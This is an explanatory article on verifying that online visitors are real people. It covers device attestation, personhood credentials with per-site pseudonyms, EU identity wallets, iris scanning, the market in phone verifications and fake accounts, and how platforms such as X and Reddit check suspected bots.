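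The challenge has probably shut out few people so far. Its preview began on July 24, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*, and sites have to ask Google for access. Google describes the challenge as experimental on its help page and offers a picture or audio puzzle to anyone who can't complete it. According to the news site devtake, the check works on GrapheneOS if the owner installs Google's services in a restricted form, though GrapheneOS's developers point out that Google could tighten the rules at any time.

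Those alternatives protect people without an approved phone, but they weaken the check because a bot can choose whichever option is easier. An audio version can weaken a picture puzzle in the same way. If Google removes the alternatives, Doctorow's complaint comes true, including for people who don't own a smartphone.

It is also unclear how private the scheme is. Google Cloud's description of the QR challenge includes nothing like the blinding in Privacy Pass. In *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, Kushnir (2026), writing for a company that sells a competing check, argues that Google will learn which phone visited which site and when. He also warns that people who get used to scanning codes to enter websites will scan codes that criminals put in front of them, which is easier to confirm from everyday experience.

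### A rack of genuine phones

An operator can buy 200 cheap Android phones, mount them on a rack and have a machine tap their screens. Each phone can pass attestation as a genuine device, because it is one. The attestation doesn't establish that a person is present, or that the 200 phones belong to 200 people.

Kushnir puts the price of a suitable phone at about $30, so the rack costs $6,000. If each phone can pass one check a day, the rack passes 73,000 in a year at about 8 cents each, excluding electricity and repairs. At ten checks a day, the cost per check falls below one cent, compared with 2.4 cents per picture puzzle for the Halligan solver. Whether the QR code makes fraud "economically unviable" therefore depends on how often one phone may pass, and Google's public description gives no limit. A tight limit would inconvenience someone who shops, logs in and comments on several sites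 in an evening.

The shoe shop could allow one pair per phone. An operator who wanted 30 pairs would then need 30 phones, which would cost $900. If he resold the shoes at a profit of $50 a pair, he would still make $600 after paying for the phones, and he could use the same phones at the next sale.

Blind tokens prevent the shop from recognising a customer's phone, so it can't tell when two tokens came from the same one. The attester has to count each phone's tokens instead, because it can see the device. AppleInsider reports that Apple's limits can take account of whether a phone follows typical patterns of use or looks like part of a click farm. A phone that never moves, never rings and requests tokens all night should be fairly easy to spot. But an operator can make his phones scroll through videos and rest overnight, and a school's set of identical tablets may look a lot like a click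 farm.

Google is also testing a check for the person rather than the phone. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) describes a challenge in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam while software tracks points on the hand. If the camera's picture is real, this might reveal when nobody is standing at the rack, but one person could still wave for all 200 phones.

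Even a perfect count of devices would not give the number of people, because a family that shares one tablet would count as one visitor, and someone who still has an old phone could count as two.

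## Credentials that prove a person exists without naming them

To count people rather than phones, a site needs help from someone who has checked the people. Adler and colleagues describe a way to do this without giving the site anyone's name. An issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company, checks a person once and gives her a personhood credential, a digital credential that shows she is a real person but not which one. She keeps it on her phone and can use it at any site that trusts the issuer.

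The credential has to meet two requirements. First, each issuer must give a person at most one, so it must be able to recognise an applicant who already has one. Without this limit, one person could collect a thousand credentials and open a thousand accounts. Second, use of the credential must be untraceable. A person has a different pseudonym on each site, and the sites and the issuer can't connect those pseudonyms even if they pool their records. Without this privacy, the credential would be an ordinary identity number.

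### Counting people without identifying them

A per-site pseudonym is the code a site uses to recognize a credential holder. It has to be the same every time she visits that site and different on every other site. Her phone can compute it from a secret number in her credential and the site's public number.

One method, shown again with small numbers, raises each site's number to the power of the customer's secret, modulo 23. Say the shoe shop's number is 2, a forum's number is 3 and the customer's secret is 6. Her code at the shop is 2⁶ = 64, or 18 modulo 23, and her code at the forum is 3⁶ = 729, or 16 modulo 23. If she returns to the shop for a second pair, her phone can only produce 18 again, and the shop refuses the order. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work back from a code to the secret, or tell that her codes at the two sites belong to the same person.

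She could invent a code, so her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the shop check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The issuer publishes a list of keys, one for each credential, and each key has a matching secret stored only on the holder's phone. The proof shows that the code comes from the secret for one of the listed keys, without revealing which key.

With these codes, a forum can ban someone without knowing who she is. If she tries to open a new account with the same credential, the forum will receive the code it has banned. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could also allow each holder three accounts instead of one, with no visible connection between them.

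An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of which credential it gave someone can't cancel that credential if she loses her phone. If it gives her a replacement, she may end up with two. Short expiry dates reduce the problem, because she can wait for the old credential to expire before she collects another.

Adler and colleagues relied on AI's inability in 2024 to pass as a person offline or forge sound cryptography. Issuers will have to keep rechecking the cryptography as AI gets better at mathematics, since a flaw in it could let an attacker create credentials for any number of fake people for almost nothing.

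### How it differs from other checks

Identity documents, age checks and liveness checks (a live selfie or video) also require a person to prove something, but they give a site different information.

| | Is a person there now? | Is this person here only once? | Does the site learn who it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Not shown | Yes, if the site keeps the document number | Yes |
| Age check | Not shown | Not shown | Depends on the method |
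| Liveness check | Yes, if the picture is real | Not shown | It may receive a face |
| Personhood credential | Not shown | Yes, within the issuers' limits | No |

One adult can pass an age check for a thousand accounts, and a child will fail it despite being a person. Liveness checks also depend on a camera the visitor controls. For *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) wrote a browser extension that replaced the live picture with a prepared selfie. The extension got past the facial age check of Yoti, the most widely used provider in their study.

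An identity document isn't a personhood credential, even if it uses strong cryptography. Estonians can sign contracts online with their national identity card, for example, but the card's purpose is to show who signed.

### How an issuer knows that someone is new

Cryptography can stop people from using a credential twice, but not from collecting two credentials under different names. To prevent that, the issuer needs some fact about each person that is hard to duplicate.

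World, the largest project of this kind, verifies people by scanning their irises. A device the size of a beach ball turns the iris pattern into a 12,800-digit code, and the person receives some cryptocurrency as a reward, according to *The Orb's Eye* from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University. World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had verified about 17.9 million people by its own count, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a general website that accepted only World's credential would turn away nearly everyone.

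Almost everybody has an iris, including people without passports, but telling millions of irises apart is much harder than unlocking a phone. A phone compares a face with one stored face, while an issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, and any of those comparisons could produce a false match. If *N* people have enrolled and each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, the chance of turning away a genuine newcomer is roughly *N* × *f*. With 18 million people enrolled, keeping that chance below 1% requires *f* to be below one in 1.8 billion. Sites also have to trust the scanner and its operator, because a tampered device could enrol people who don't exist. World has published its device's design, but Adler and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully settle whether a particular device can be trusted.

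States have usually counted their people already. According to Porcelli, every EU country must offer people a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds state-issued identity data that must be unique to the person within that country. Someone entitled to wallets from two countries might therefore be counted twice, and someone from outside the EU may not be counted at all. Foreign documents partly solve the second problem. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that software can check, but an American driving licence often reaches a website as a photograph, which AI can fake.

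Some communities would rather not depend on a state or a company for credentials. In a web of trust, existing members vouch for newcomers. Friends can confirm that someone exists, but they may not know that he has also joined under another name through his colleagues. At a pseudonym party, everyone collects a credential in person at the same hour, and nobody can attend two parties at once. This is a simple and fairly convincing way to limit each person to one credential, but it excludes anyone who is ill, at work or far from a meeting.

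Idena moved the event online and had all its members solve puzzles at the same time. Members no longer had to travel, but the weakness of puzzles returned, and some members rented out their keys. Idena had several thousand members in April 2022, and Proof of Humanity, which relies on vouching, had about 17,000 that year.

### PACT and the price of an account

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which browser makers and Cloudflare announced in June 2026, would not count people. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a site worried about bulk abuse needs only a limit tied to something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing.

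Suppose a woman pays for a VPN, a service that hides her network address and often gets her blocked as a suspected bot. Under PACT, the VPN company gives her browser some anonymous endorsements. When she visits the shoe shop, the browser exchanges one for a credential that contains a hidden counter. The shop can raise the counter when she behaves well and lower it when she doesn't, but it learns only whether she is within its limit, not the total. If she has no suitable endorsement, she can solve a CAPTCHA or log in, as she would today.

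The shop doesn't learn which company endorsed her, only that it's one the shop trusts. Otherwise, an endorsement from a dating site would reveal that she has an account there. But this also means the shop must give every newcomer the same initial access, based on how far it trusts the weakest endorser. If the shop accepts both a $5 subscription and an email account that costs five cents, an attacker will use email accounts, and the shop can't treat them with more suspicion. Mozilla proposes a private calculation that would let sites see how much abuse came through each endorser overall and drop the bad ones.

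Mozilla describes phone numbers and email addresses as naturally scarce. Adler and colleagues say they are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. Both can be right, because a price per account can deter bulk copying without stopping someone with 40 phone numbers from voting 40 times in an online poll.

### The Clear Human Web, step by step

Porcelli's Clear Human Web shows how a state's register could be used to confirm that a site's visitors are real people without the site seeing the register. It is only a design, but it uses existing standards wherever possible. Under rules that apply from December 24, 2026, a site that asks an EU wallet for data has to register with the authorities. Porcelli puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites so that every blog doesn't have to register.

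1. Once in each period, say a week, the customer's browser asks the issuer for tokens. The issuer asks her wallet to prove that it holds valid identity data, without requesting her name or any other detail. The wallet also supplies a pseudonym that it has created for this issuer.
2. The issuer checks the state's signature and makes sure that the state hasn't revoked the data. It records only the pseudonym and how often it has supplied tokens to it.
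3. The browser makes *k* random tokens and disguises them. The issuer signs them without seeing them, using blind signatures like those in Privacy Pass.
4. When she visits the shoe shop, its server replies with a list of the issuers it accepts. Her browser repeats the request with a token attached.
5. The shop checks the signature against the issuer's public key and confirms that it hasn't seen the token before. It then opens a session, and she can look at as many pages as its speed limit allows without spending another token.
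6. At the end of the period the issuer changes its key, and any unused tokens expire.

Neither the wallet nor the issuer takes part in the visit. The next table shows what each party can learn from the exchange.

| | What it learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | A valid token came from a particular issuer | Who she is, and whether she has been there before |
| The issuer | A holder of valid identity data collected tokens, when, and how often | Where she spends them |
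| The state, if it only supplies the identity data | Nothing about her tokens or visits | When she collects tokens, and what she reads |
| The state, if it runs the issuer or obtains its records | Who collects tokens, and how often | What she reads |

The shop still sees her network address unless she hides it with Tor, and if each country has its own issuer, the token also reveals her country. A shop and an issuer working together could also compare when tokens were collected with when they were used. If her browser collects a token at the moment she arrives, the matching times may identify her. Porcelli therefore has browsers collect tokens in advance. If hers collected some on Monday, Thursday's visitor might be any of the thousands of people who collected tokens that week.

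### How many visitors one person can be

Each issuer sets its own quota *k*, the number of tokens that it gives a person in each period. Since every new session at a site costs one token, and a site accepts each token only once,

visitors one person can be on a site in one period ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ,

where the sum covers all the issuers that the site accepts. If the shoe shop accepts three issuers, each with a quota of 5, one person can appear as at most 15 visitors. If the three issuers shared a single quota of 5, the limit would be 5. The bound also limits copying. With 15 sessions of two hours each, at 60 pages an hour, a person or her program can fetch at most 1,800 pages in the period.

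But a quota of 5 is unrealistically low. The tokens aren't tied to sites, and a browser that protects its owner's privacy uses each one only once. Somebody who opens 100 sessions a week across the web needs 100 tokens, and she could use all 100 at the shoe shop. If three issuers each set their quotas that high, she could appear there as 300 different visitors. The scheme would slow down a large scraper, but it couldn't enforce a limit of one pair per customer.

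Even this bound holds only if every issuer the site accepts is honest and each person uses a single pseudonym at each issuer. A dishonest issuer could sign tokens for machines or ignore its own quota, and the remedy is to remove it from the list of trusted issuers. Porcelli leaves open who should keep that list.

Today's wallets don't meet the condition about pseudonyms. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym, but under the EU's current design people can hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer and delete them when they like. Nothing ties a pseudonym to the identity data the wallet presents with it. A person who has used up her 100 tokens can create another pseudonym and collect 100 more. She may also have more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

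The issuer could instead count how often the same identity data is presented, since it can recognise repeats. But this relies on a privacy weakness in the wallets, and it would stop working once wallets used a fresh copy of the data each time. The EU's technical framework still requires a limit on pseudonyms and describes it as necessary in the long run, but the current design doesn't support one. For now, a token can show that someone with a state identity is behind a visitor, but not whether the same person is behind other visitors too.

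Porcelli's final version would solve this by removing the tokens and the issuer. The wallet would prove directly to the site that it held valid identity data, and would compute a pseudonym from that data, the site and the period. Each person would then count as only one visitor per site, so the shoe shop could enforce its rule. Phones can already produce a related proof in under a second, but the published method reveals at least one personal detail and doesn't include pseudonyms.

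### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential doesn't show who is at the keyboard. Porcelli deliberately lets a holder have an assistant use her browser, and counts the assistant's visits against her quota. The site can't distinguish a stranger who has rented the credential from the holder or her assistant.

The credential also doesn't show who wrote a text, since a verified person can still paste in a review that a language model wrote. Site owners in the Clear Human Web would have a badge showing that a person vouches for the site's address, but a language model could still have written every page.

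The credential also doesn't show that anything its holder says is true. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who has an AI agent run a romance scam from a verified dating profile. The credential doesn't prevent the scam, but it limits the scammer to a few profiles and makes a ban hard to evade. Those limits help more against fraud that needs many accounts, such as a fake petition with thousands of signatures, than against a romance scam, where one convincing profile may be enough to rob someone.

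### People without papers, and the power to revoke

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity usable online, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. The Clear Human Web would exclude everybody without an EU wallet or a suitable phone. A site could accept several kinds of credential, and Adler and colleagues argue that well-designed ones might help people whom digital identity systems now exclude. The site could also offer a CAPTCHA to everyone else, as PACT would, but bots could use that option too.

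A better answer is to require credentials only for the parts of a service that depend on counting people. A forum could let anyone read and post, but count only verified members in its polls. People would still feel pressure to enrol, since readers may come to discount posts from those without a credential.

The power to revoke IDs is a harder problem. Minocha and colleagues warn that badly designed digital licences could let governments "halt Internet access for arbitrary citizens" by invalidating their IDs. Porcelli accepts that a state could do this in the Clear Human Web, and notes that the person could keep using her existing tokens until the period ended, which would be a week at most if periods were weekly. That delay would be useful after a clerical error, but it would give a dissident little protection against a hostile government. The state would have the same power in the final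 version, which has no tokens.

Credentials that don't depend on the state would offer more protection. A private issuer that relies on passports is only partly independent of the state, because it will probably ask for a valid passport again when the credential expires.

### Too few issuers, or too many

If everyone depends on one issuer, it can exclude people, change its rules or demand more data, and its users have no alternative. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, even though a person could then collect a credential from each one. They accept this because it is much easier to limit abuse by people with three credentials than by people with 100.

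Sites may not use several issuers even when they are available. Age checks, which many American states now require for pornography, show how such a market can develop. Minocha and colleagues examined the million most popular websites as they appeared from Texas, Georgia and New York. In Texas and Georgia, which require the checks, they found Yoti on more than 60% of the sites that used an outside provider. The market is somewhat less concentrated than that figure suggests, because about 700 of the roughly 1,000 sites with Yoti appeared to belong to a single operator, Hammy Media.

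New issuers might also struggle, according to Mozilla, because a site that can't see which issuer vouched for a visitor can't easily tell whether a newcomer is doing a good job. The site may then stick to issuers it already knows.

### Irises and fourth parties

People can replace a stolen password but not their irises. INSS considers the Orb, World's iris scanner, a potential security risk if hostile actors gain control of it, and regulators in several countries have investigated or restricted World. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that World had begun scanning people in Rome while its scans were "undone" in another country. Hashing and encrypting the iris data reduces the harm if it is stolen, but people being scanned have no practical way to check what the device keeps.

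The personhood paper endorses no particular system, and its authors disagreed about whether to rely on biometrics, government documents or vouching. It discloses that Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, where two of its three corresponding authors worked, and a co-founder of the company that led World's early development.

Checking documents instead of irises creates its own privacy problems. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law in 2025, with the majority reasoning that sites and their providers had "every incentive to assure users of their privacy." Minocha and colleagues tested that assumption by analysing the software of Yoti, an age-check company. Depending on the method, a visitor might submit a photograph of their face, an identity document or card details. During the face check, Yoti also collected details such as the device's model, memory and connection type, which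 could help to recognise the device later.

Some of the data also reached companies other than Yoti, which Minocha and colleagues call "fourth parties" because they sit behind the company that the website hired. When a visitor proved her age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe received her card details and the address of the site that had sent her to Yoti, so it could connect a named cardholder with a visit to a pornography site. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, the team's summary of the work, reports that Yoti says it has since fixed this leak, though the researchers haven't confirmed it.

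Blind tokens collected in advance would prevent this leak, because the issuer and its contractors wouldn't know which site the visitor was going to. They wouldn't stop an issuer from collecting too much data at enrolment or passing it on. Minocha and colleagues recommend legal limits on collection and a public, machine-readable list of every company that receives the data. Personhood issuers would need similar rules, since users can't check an issuer's contracts from its cryptography.

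### Whom people would trust

People's trust in an issuer depends on what they need the credential for. In Ide and Sharma's *Verifying Humanness*, participants trusted governments most overall and preferred them for access to public services. For social media, they preferred private companies under outside supervision. One said, "I don't want another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram." For health and financial claims, they favoured supervised non-profits or companies in the relevant industry.

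The study had only 27 participants, and the published summary doesn't say how many held each view, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are. Some of the reasons were mistaken. For example, one participant trusted a bank to issue credentials because of HIPAA, an American law about medical records.

In Ide and Sharma's interviews with 23 people, participants worried about the unknown risks of personhood credentials compared with familiar checks. Some suggested regular biometric checks to confirm that the original holder was still using the credential. These checks would make a credential harder to lend, but people would have to give more sensitive data to an issuer they weren't sure about.

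People may act differently when they have to provide a passport than they say they would in an interview. *Carded by the Internet* assigned 99 people to one of six age checks, from ticking a box to showing an official document. The tick box had the highest completion rate, and fewer people finished when the check required a government ID, though the size of the difference is uncertain with only about 16 people per check. Many were reluctant to send documents to an organisation they didn't know. A personhood credential would require the document only once, at enrolment, so its success may depend on whether people already know the issuer.

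## Identity checks that social networks have tried

No large social network appears to have required every user to have a personhood credential, so nobody has measured how that would affect bot networks. But platforms and governments have required users to prove other things, such as their legal name or control of a phone number, and the results are the closest available evidence.

### Phone numbers

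Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and the user types it in to finish signing up. This limits bots only if phone numbers are scarce. Companies with racks of SIM cards receive the codes in bulk and sell them to anyone who wants an account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, tracked their prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

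University of Cambridge researchers identified 17 sellers of account verifications. For a year ending in July 2025, they collected daily prices from four of the top ten by web traffic. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that one verification cost an average of 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At those prices, an operator can verify 1,000 accounts on X for $100.

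The averages hide large differences between countries. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index weights prices by the number of verifications on offer, according to its *Methodology*, so countries with a large stock count for more in the averages. Across all platforms, a verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring buyers to show photo ID.

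Buying a verification doesn't guarantee a working account, because the platform may still reject the sign-up. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% of the time with another, largely because the sellers used different types of number. Platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, but a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. If an operator pays 10 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account costs 48 cents with the first seller and about 11 cents with the second.

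Japan's strict rules raise the price of a Japanese number, but they do little to protect Japanese users from accounts registered elsewhere. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the study found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. It found no link between prices and elections on Facebook and Instagram, where the country isn't visible to other users. An operator who wants to influence Americans on Facebook can use a Russian number, or whichever is cheapest.

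Russia has since banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended sales of Russian numbers. Sellers based in Russia kept serving other countries. A national rule can therefore cut off one source of numbers without making accounts scarce on a platform that accepts numbers from any country.

The study measured prices, not how many fake accounts people made, so it can't show how many fewer they would make if a verification cost $5. One of the sellers, SMSPVA, told The Jerusalem Post that its customers include software testers and people protecting their personal data.

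### How long a bought account lasts

Operators can also buy ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest annual test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In late 2025 the team bought likes, comments, shares and followers for its own test posts. It identified about 30,000 fake accounts that delivered them and counted how many were gone five weeks later. It also recorded the open-market price of a fake account.

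The last column below is the price divided by the share of accounts that survived. It is only a rough guide, because the team recorded prices for different accounts from the ones that delivered the likes.

| | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,800 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
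| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |

By removing accounts after sign-up, VKontakte, Bluesky, YouTube and X more than doubled the cost of keeping one, but removals on TikTok and Instagram added less than a cent. X accounts cost almost nothing to buy, but so many disappeared that an operator would have to buy five or six to keep one. A ready-made X account also cost far less than the average phone verification, probably because sellers can use email codes or the cheapest phone numbers.

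VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, is the outlier. It allows registration only through its mobile app, which stopped the team from creating accounts automatically, and it requires advertisers to pass a government-run identity check. Those barriers may explain the price, though Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say their experiment can't establish why VKontakte did so well. Even there, about 70% of the fake engagement was still on the posts after four weeks, because the likes remained after the accounts that gave them were gone. Platforms that remove a bot network therefore also have to remove the engagement it has already produced.

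### Paid badges

Twitter's blue tick originally marked well-known accounts whose identity the company had confirmed. After Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, in 2022, anyone could get a tick by subscribing. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) compared samples of old and new holders, whose ticks looked the same but had different meanings.

One argument for charging was that a bot operator would have to pay for each account. At the original price of $8 a month, ticks for 1,000 bots would cost $8,000 a month, while phone codes for the same accounts would cost $100 once. But a subscription also makes an account more visible and makes it look more legitimate, which is worth more to a propagandist than to most users.

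Reset Tech's *Verified Disinformation* followed a pro-Kremlin network on X that doubled to 530 accounts between June and October 2024, posted at least 16,000 times and used paid ticks to reach more people. Subscribing every account at $8 would have cost $4,240 a month, which is affordable for a campaign on that scale. X had not suspended 36% of the accounts by the end of October, so paying did not fully protect the network, but it did not prompt a thorough check either.

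Smaller operators also paid for blue ticks. Sherwood News describes research by Yang and colleagues on 1,420 accounts that used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. More than 40 of them, or about 3%, had a blue tick and posted text from ChatGPT. The total share with ticks could be higher, because this count excludes accounts that had a tick but wrote their posts some other way. Some operators recovered the fee through X's payments to popular accounts and boasted of making hundreds of dollars a month.

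These studies show that a paid tick is poor evidence of a real person. They don't show whether charging reduced the number of bots, because they looked only at bot networks that were still active. To find that out, researchers would need to know how many bot operators decided against buying ticks.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One breach concerned the tick that marks accounts as "verified". PPC Land reports that the Commission found anyone could buy this status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that this breached the Act's ban on deceptive practices. The Commission objected to the word "verified" because it misled users, so X could have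 charged for a badge that promised only extra features.

### Real names in South Korea and China

South Korea went much further than phone codes. From July 2007, a law required large websites to confirm users' identities before letting them post, usually by matching a name with the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. Users could still post under a nickname. The law was a response to abusive comments rather than to bots. In 2009, the government extended it to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

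South Korea's real-name verification law had a small effect on abuse. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2011) analysed posts on a leading discussion forum and found a clearer improvement in people's language, especially among heavy users. Participation dropped at first but recovered. The two results are compatible because one forum can improve more than the country as a whole, and neither suggests that verifying people's names is enough to make them polite.

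The law also encouraged websites to store the data that thieves wanted. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of 50 million people. Anyone with a stolen name and number could then pass the same check on another site, so each theft harmed the people in the database and made the check less reliable.

The law was hard to apply to foreign sites. In 2009, Google disabled uploads and comments on YouTube's South Korean version rather than collect users' names, and users got around this by choosing another country in their settings. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. The judges found no sign that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts, and noted that it had driven users to foreign sites.

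China has kept and tightened its identity rules. Beijing's city government gave microblogs, including Weibo, until March 2012 to identify everyone who posted, though Weibo's owner admitted to investors soon afterwards that it hadn't checked everybody. A national law has required identification since 2017. Most people comply by linking a phone number, which can be traced to them because they have to show identification to buy a SIM card. Users can generally display any name, but in 2023 the main platforms began requiring their most-followed commentators to show their real names.

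*Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) found signs that the Weibo rule had stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. Paid commenting networks survived, and regulators were still campaigning against them a decade later. The effect of identification is hard to separate from everything else that affects online speech in China, where the authorities can punish someone for a post once they know who wrote it.

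### X and Reddit check the accounts they suspect

X introduced a liveness check in October 2026. It applies to accounts that X's systems flag for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that these accounts have to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, the iPhone's face and fingerprint checks. X plans to let users wave a hand at the camera instead.

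Reddit announced a similar policy on March 25. According to PPC Land, Reddit would label permitted bots, keep removing harmful ones, improve its tools for reporting them and ask some accounts to prove that a person is present. Biometric Update reports that unusually fast posting can prompt a check. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks use Face ID or passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit is also considering World ID, the iris-based credential.

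Reddit has shown an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted bots since March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label identifies openly automated accounts, such as weather bots, but an operator using bots to pose as satisfied customers won't ask for one.

Both networks' checks establish less than a personhood credential would. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* that Face ID needs somebody to look at the phone, which "gets you pretty far". It does go a long way toward showing that a person is present, but the phone compares the face with the one its owner enrolled and tells the site only that they matched, so one person can unlock 40 accounts with the same face. A passkey can prove even less, since many devices accept a PIN instead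 of a face, and a program can imitate a passkey if the site doesn't also require device attestation. The Zurich researchers who ran the Change My View experiment read every AI-written comment before posting it, so they could have passed a Face ID prompt on any of their accounts.

Neither Reddit nor X appears to have published how many accounts it has challenged, or how many of those belonged to people, but both publish removal figures. CyberInsider gives Reddit's figure as about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. Ngugi (2026) reports in *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* that X had removed more than 1.7 million bots between January and early September, a total that Reddit would reach in 17 days. The companies are evidently counting different things. It is also impossible to tell whether a large number reflects good detection or a large bot population without knowing how many bots remain.

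Critics say that Reddit's policy covers only accounts that look suspicious. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that a company can buy an old account, post a fake recommendation and raise its ranking with votes bought at two cents each. It estimates that about 40 cents' worth of votes is enough to put the post among those that chatbots tend to quote. A single post from an established account gives Reddit little reason to ask for a face check.

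X faces the opposite complaint, that it suspects too many people. Ngugi says X hid 34 of 59 replies to a post by the investor Paul Graham as likely spam. Nikita Bier, X's head of product until August, said that 95% of them were from language-model bots. If so, X correctly hid 32 replies from bots and wrongly hid two from people. A month before the liveness check began, the Japanese writer Funaki (2026) reported a sudden wave of suspensions for deceptive behaviour in *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*. Many of the people complaining used their accounts to swap fan merchandise, which probably means repeatedly posting similar messages to strangers. X later lifted some of the suspensions.

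Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Facebook and Instagram users who lose their accounts by mistake often can appeal only to another AI system. A selfie liveness check is much better for them than a suspension, because it gives them a way to get back in that takes only a minute.

### Checking some accounts or all of them

Suppose a network has 950,000 human users and 50,000 bots. Its detection system flags 60% of the bots and 1% of the people. The liveness check then passes 95% of the people and 20% of the bots that take it. These invented numbers illustrate how different the two policies are.

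| | Check flagged accounts | Check everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People who have to take the check | 9,500 | 950,000 |
| People wrongly rejected | 475 | 47,500 |
| Bots rejected | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| Bots that remain | 26,000 | 10,000 |

Checking everyone removes 16,000 more bots than checking only suspects, but it also rejects about 47,000 more people. A network that earns money from its users will prefer to check only suspects, unless the check almost never fails a real person or the network has a good way to readmit people who were wrongly rejected.

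However, the smaller total is spread less evenly. If everyone takes the check once, each person has a 5% chance of being rejected. If the network checks only suspects, most people never take it, but someone who posts quickly or uses unusual software may have to take it every month. With an independent 5% chance of rejection each time, that person has a 46% chance of being rejected at least once in a year.

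An operator also learns more from selective checks than from a check that everyone takes at sign-up, which doesn't show him which behaviour looks suspicious. He can run 100 accounts that post every ten minutes and 100 that post once an hour. If X challenges 30 accounts in the first group and two in the second, he knows to slow down. X has sometimes made this learning easier. In July it spent 24 hours posting live updates on its campaign against chatbots (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*), and operators could read them.

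But slowing an operator down has some value, because if each account can safely post only a sixth as often, the operator needs six times as many accounts to produce the same volume.

Selective liveness checks add little to the labour costs of someone who runs 1,000 accounts. If X challenges 5% of the accounts in a month and each check takes 30 seconds, one person can clear them all in 25 minutes. Even if X checked all 1,000, the same person could finish in a little over eight hours, because a liveness check doesn't stop someone from passing it again for another account. How many accounts X checks therefore matters less to the operator than whether the network checks that each account belongs to a different person.

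Taking away the reward may work better than either. In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies, mostly to build an audience. Ngugi reports that automated replies then fell sharply among cryptocurrency accounts, where some schemes had paid people in tokens for posting. One of the platforms behind those schemes closed and another moved to ordinary influencer marketing. The purge and the end of the payments happened close together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop.

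Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep out children under 16. Meta has removed 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Removes 1.5 Million Under-16 Accounts* (2026), and regulators are examining both children who got past the checks and users who were wrongly restricted. The number of removals is little help in estimating how many accounts are bots, because an age check doesn't establish how many different people hold the accounts.

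### How much of this applies to personhood credentials

The market for phone numbers is probably the best guide to the problems a personhood requirement would face. Phone numbers were also supposed to be hard to get in bulk, and platforms could limit each number to one account. The limit failed because bot operators can buy SIM cards by the thousand. They can't manufacture irises or valid passports, so they would have to find a real person for each extra credential. We can't infer from the phone prices what that person would charge.

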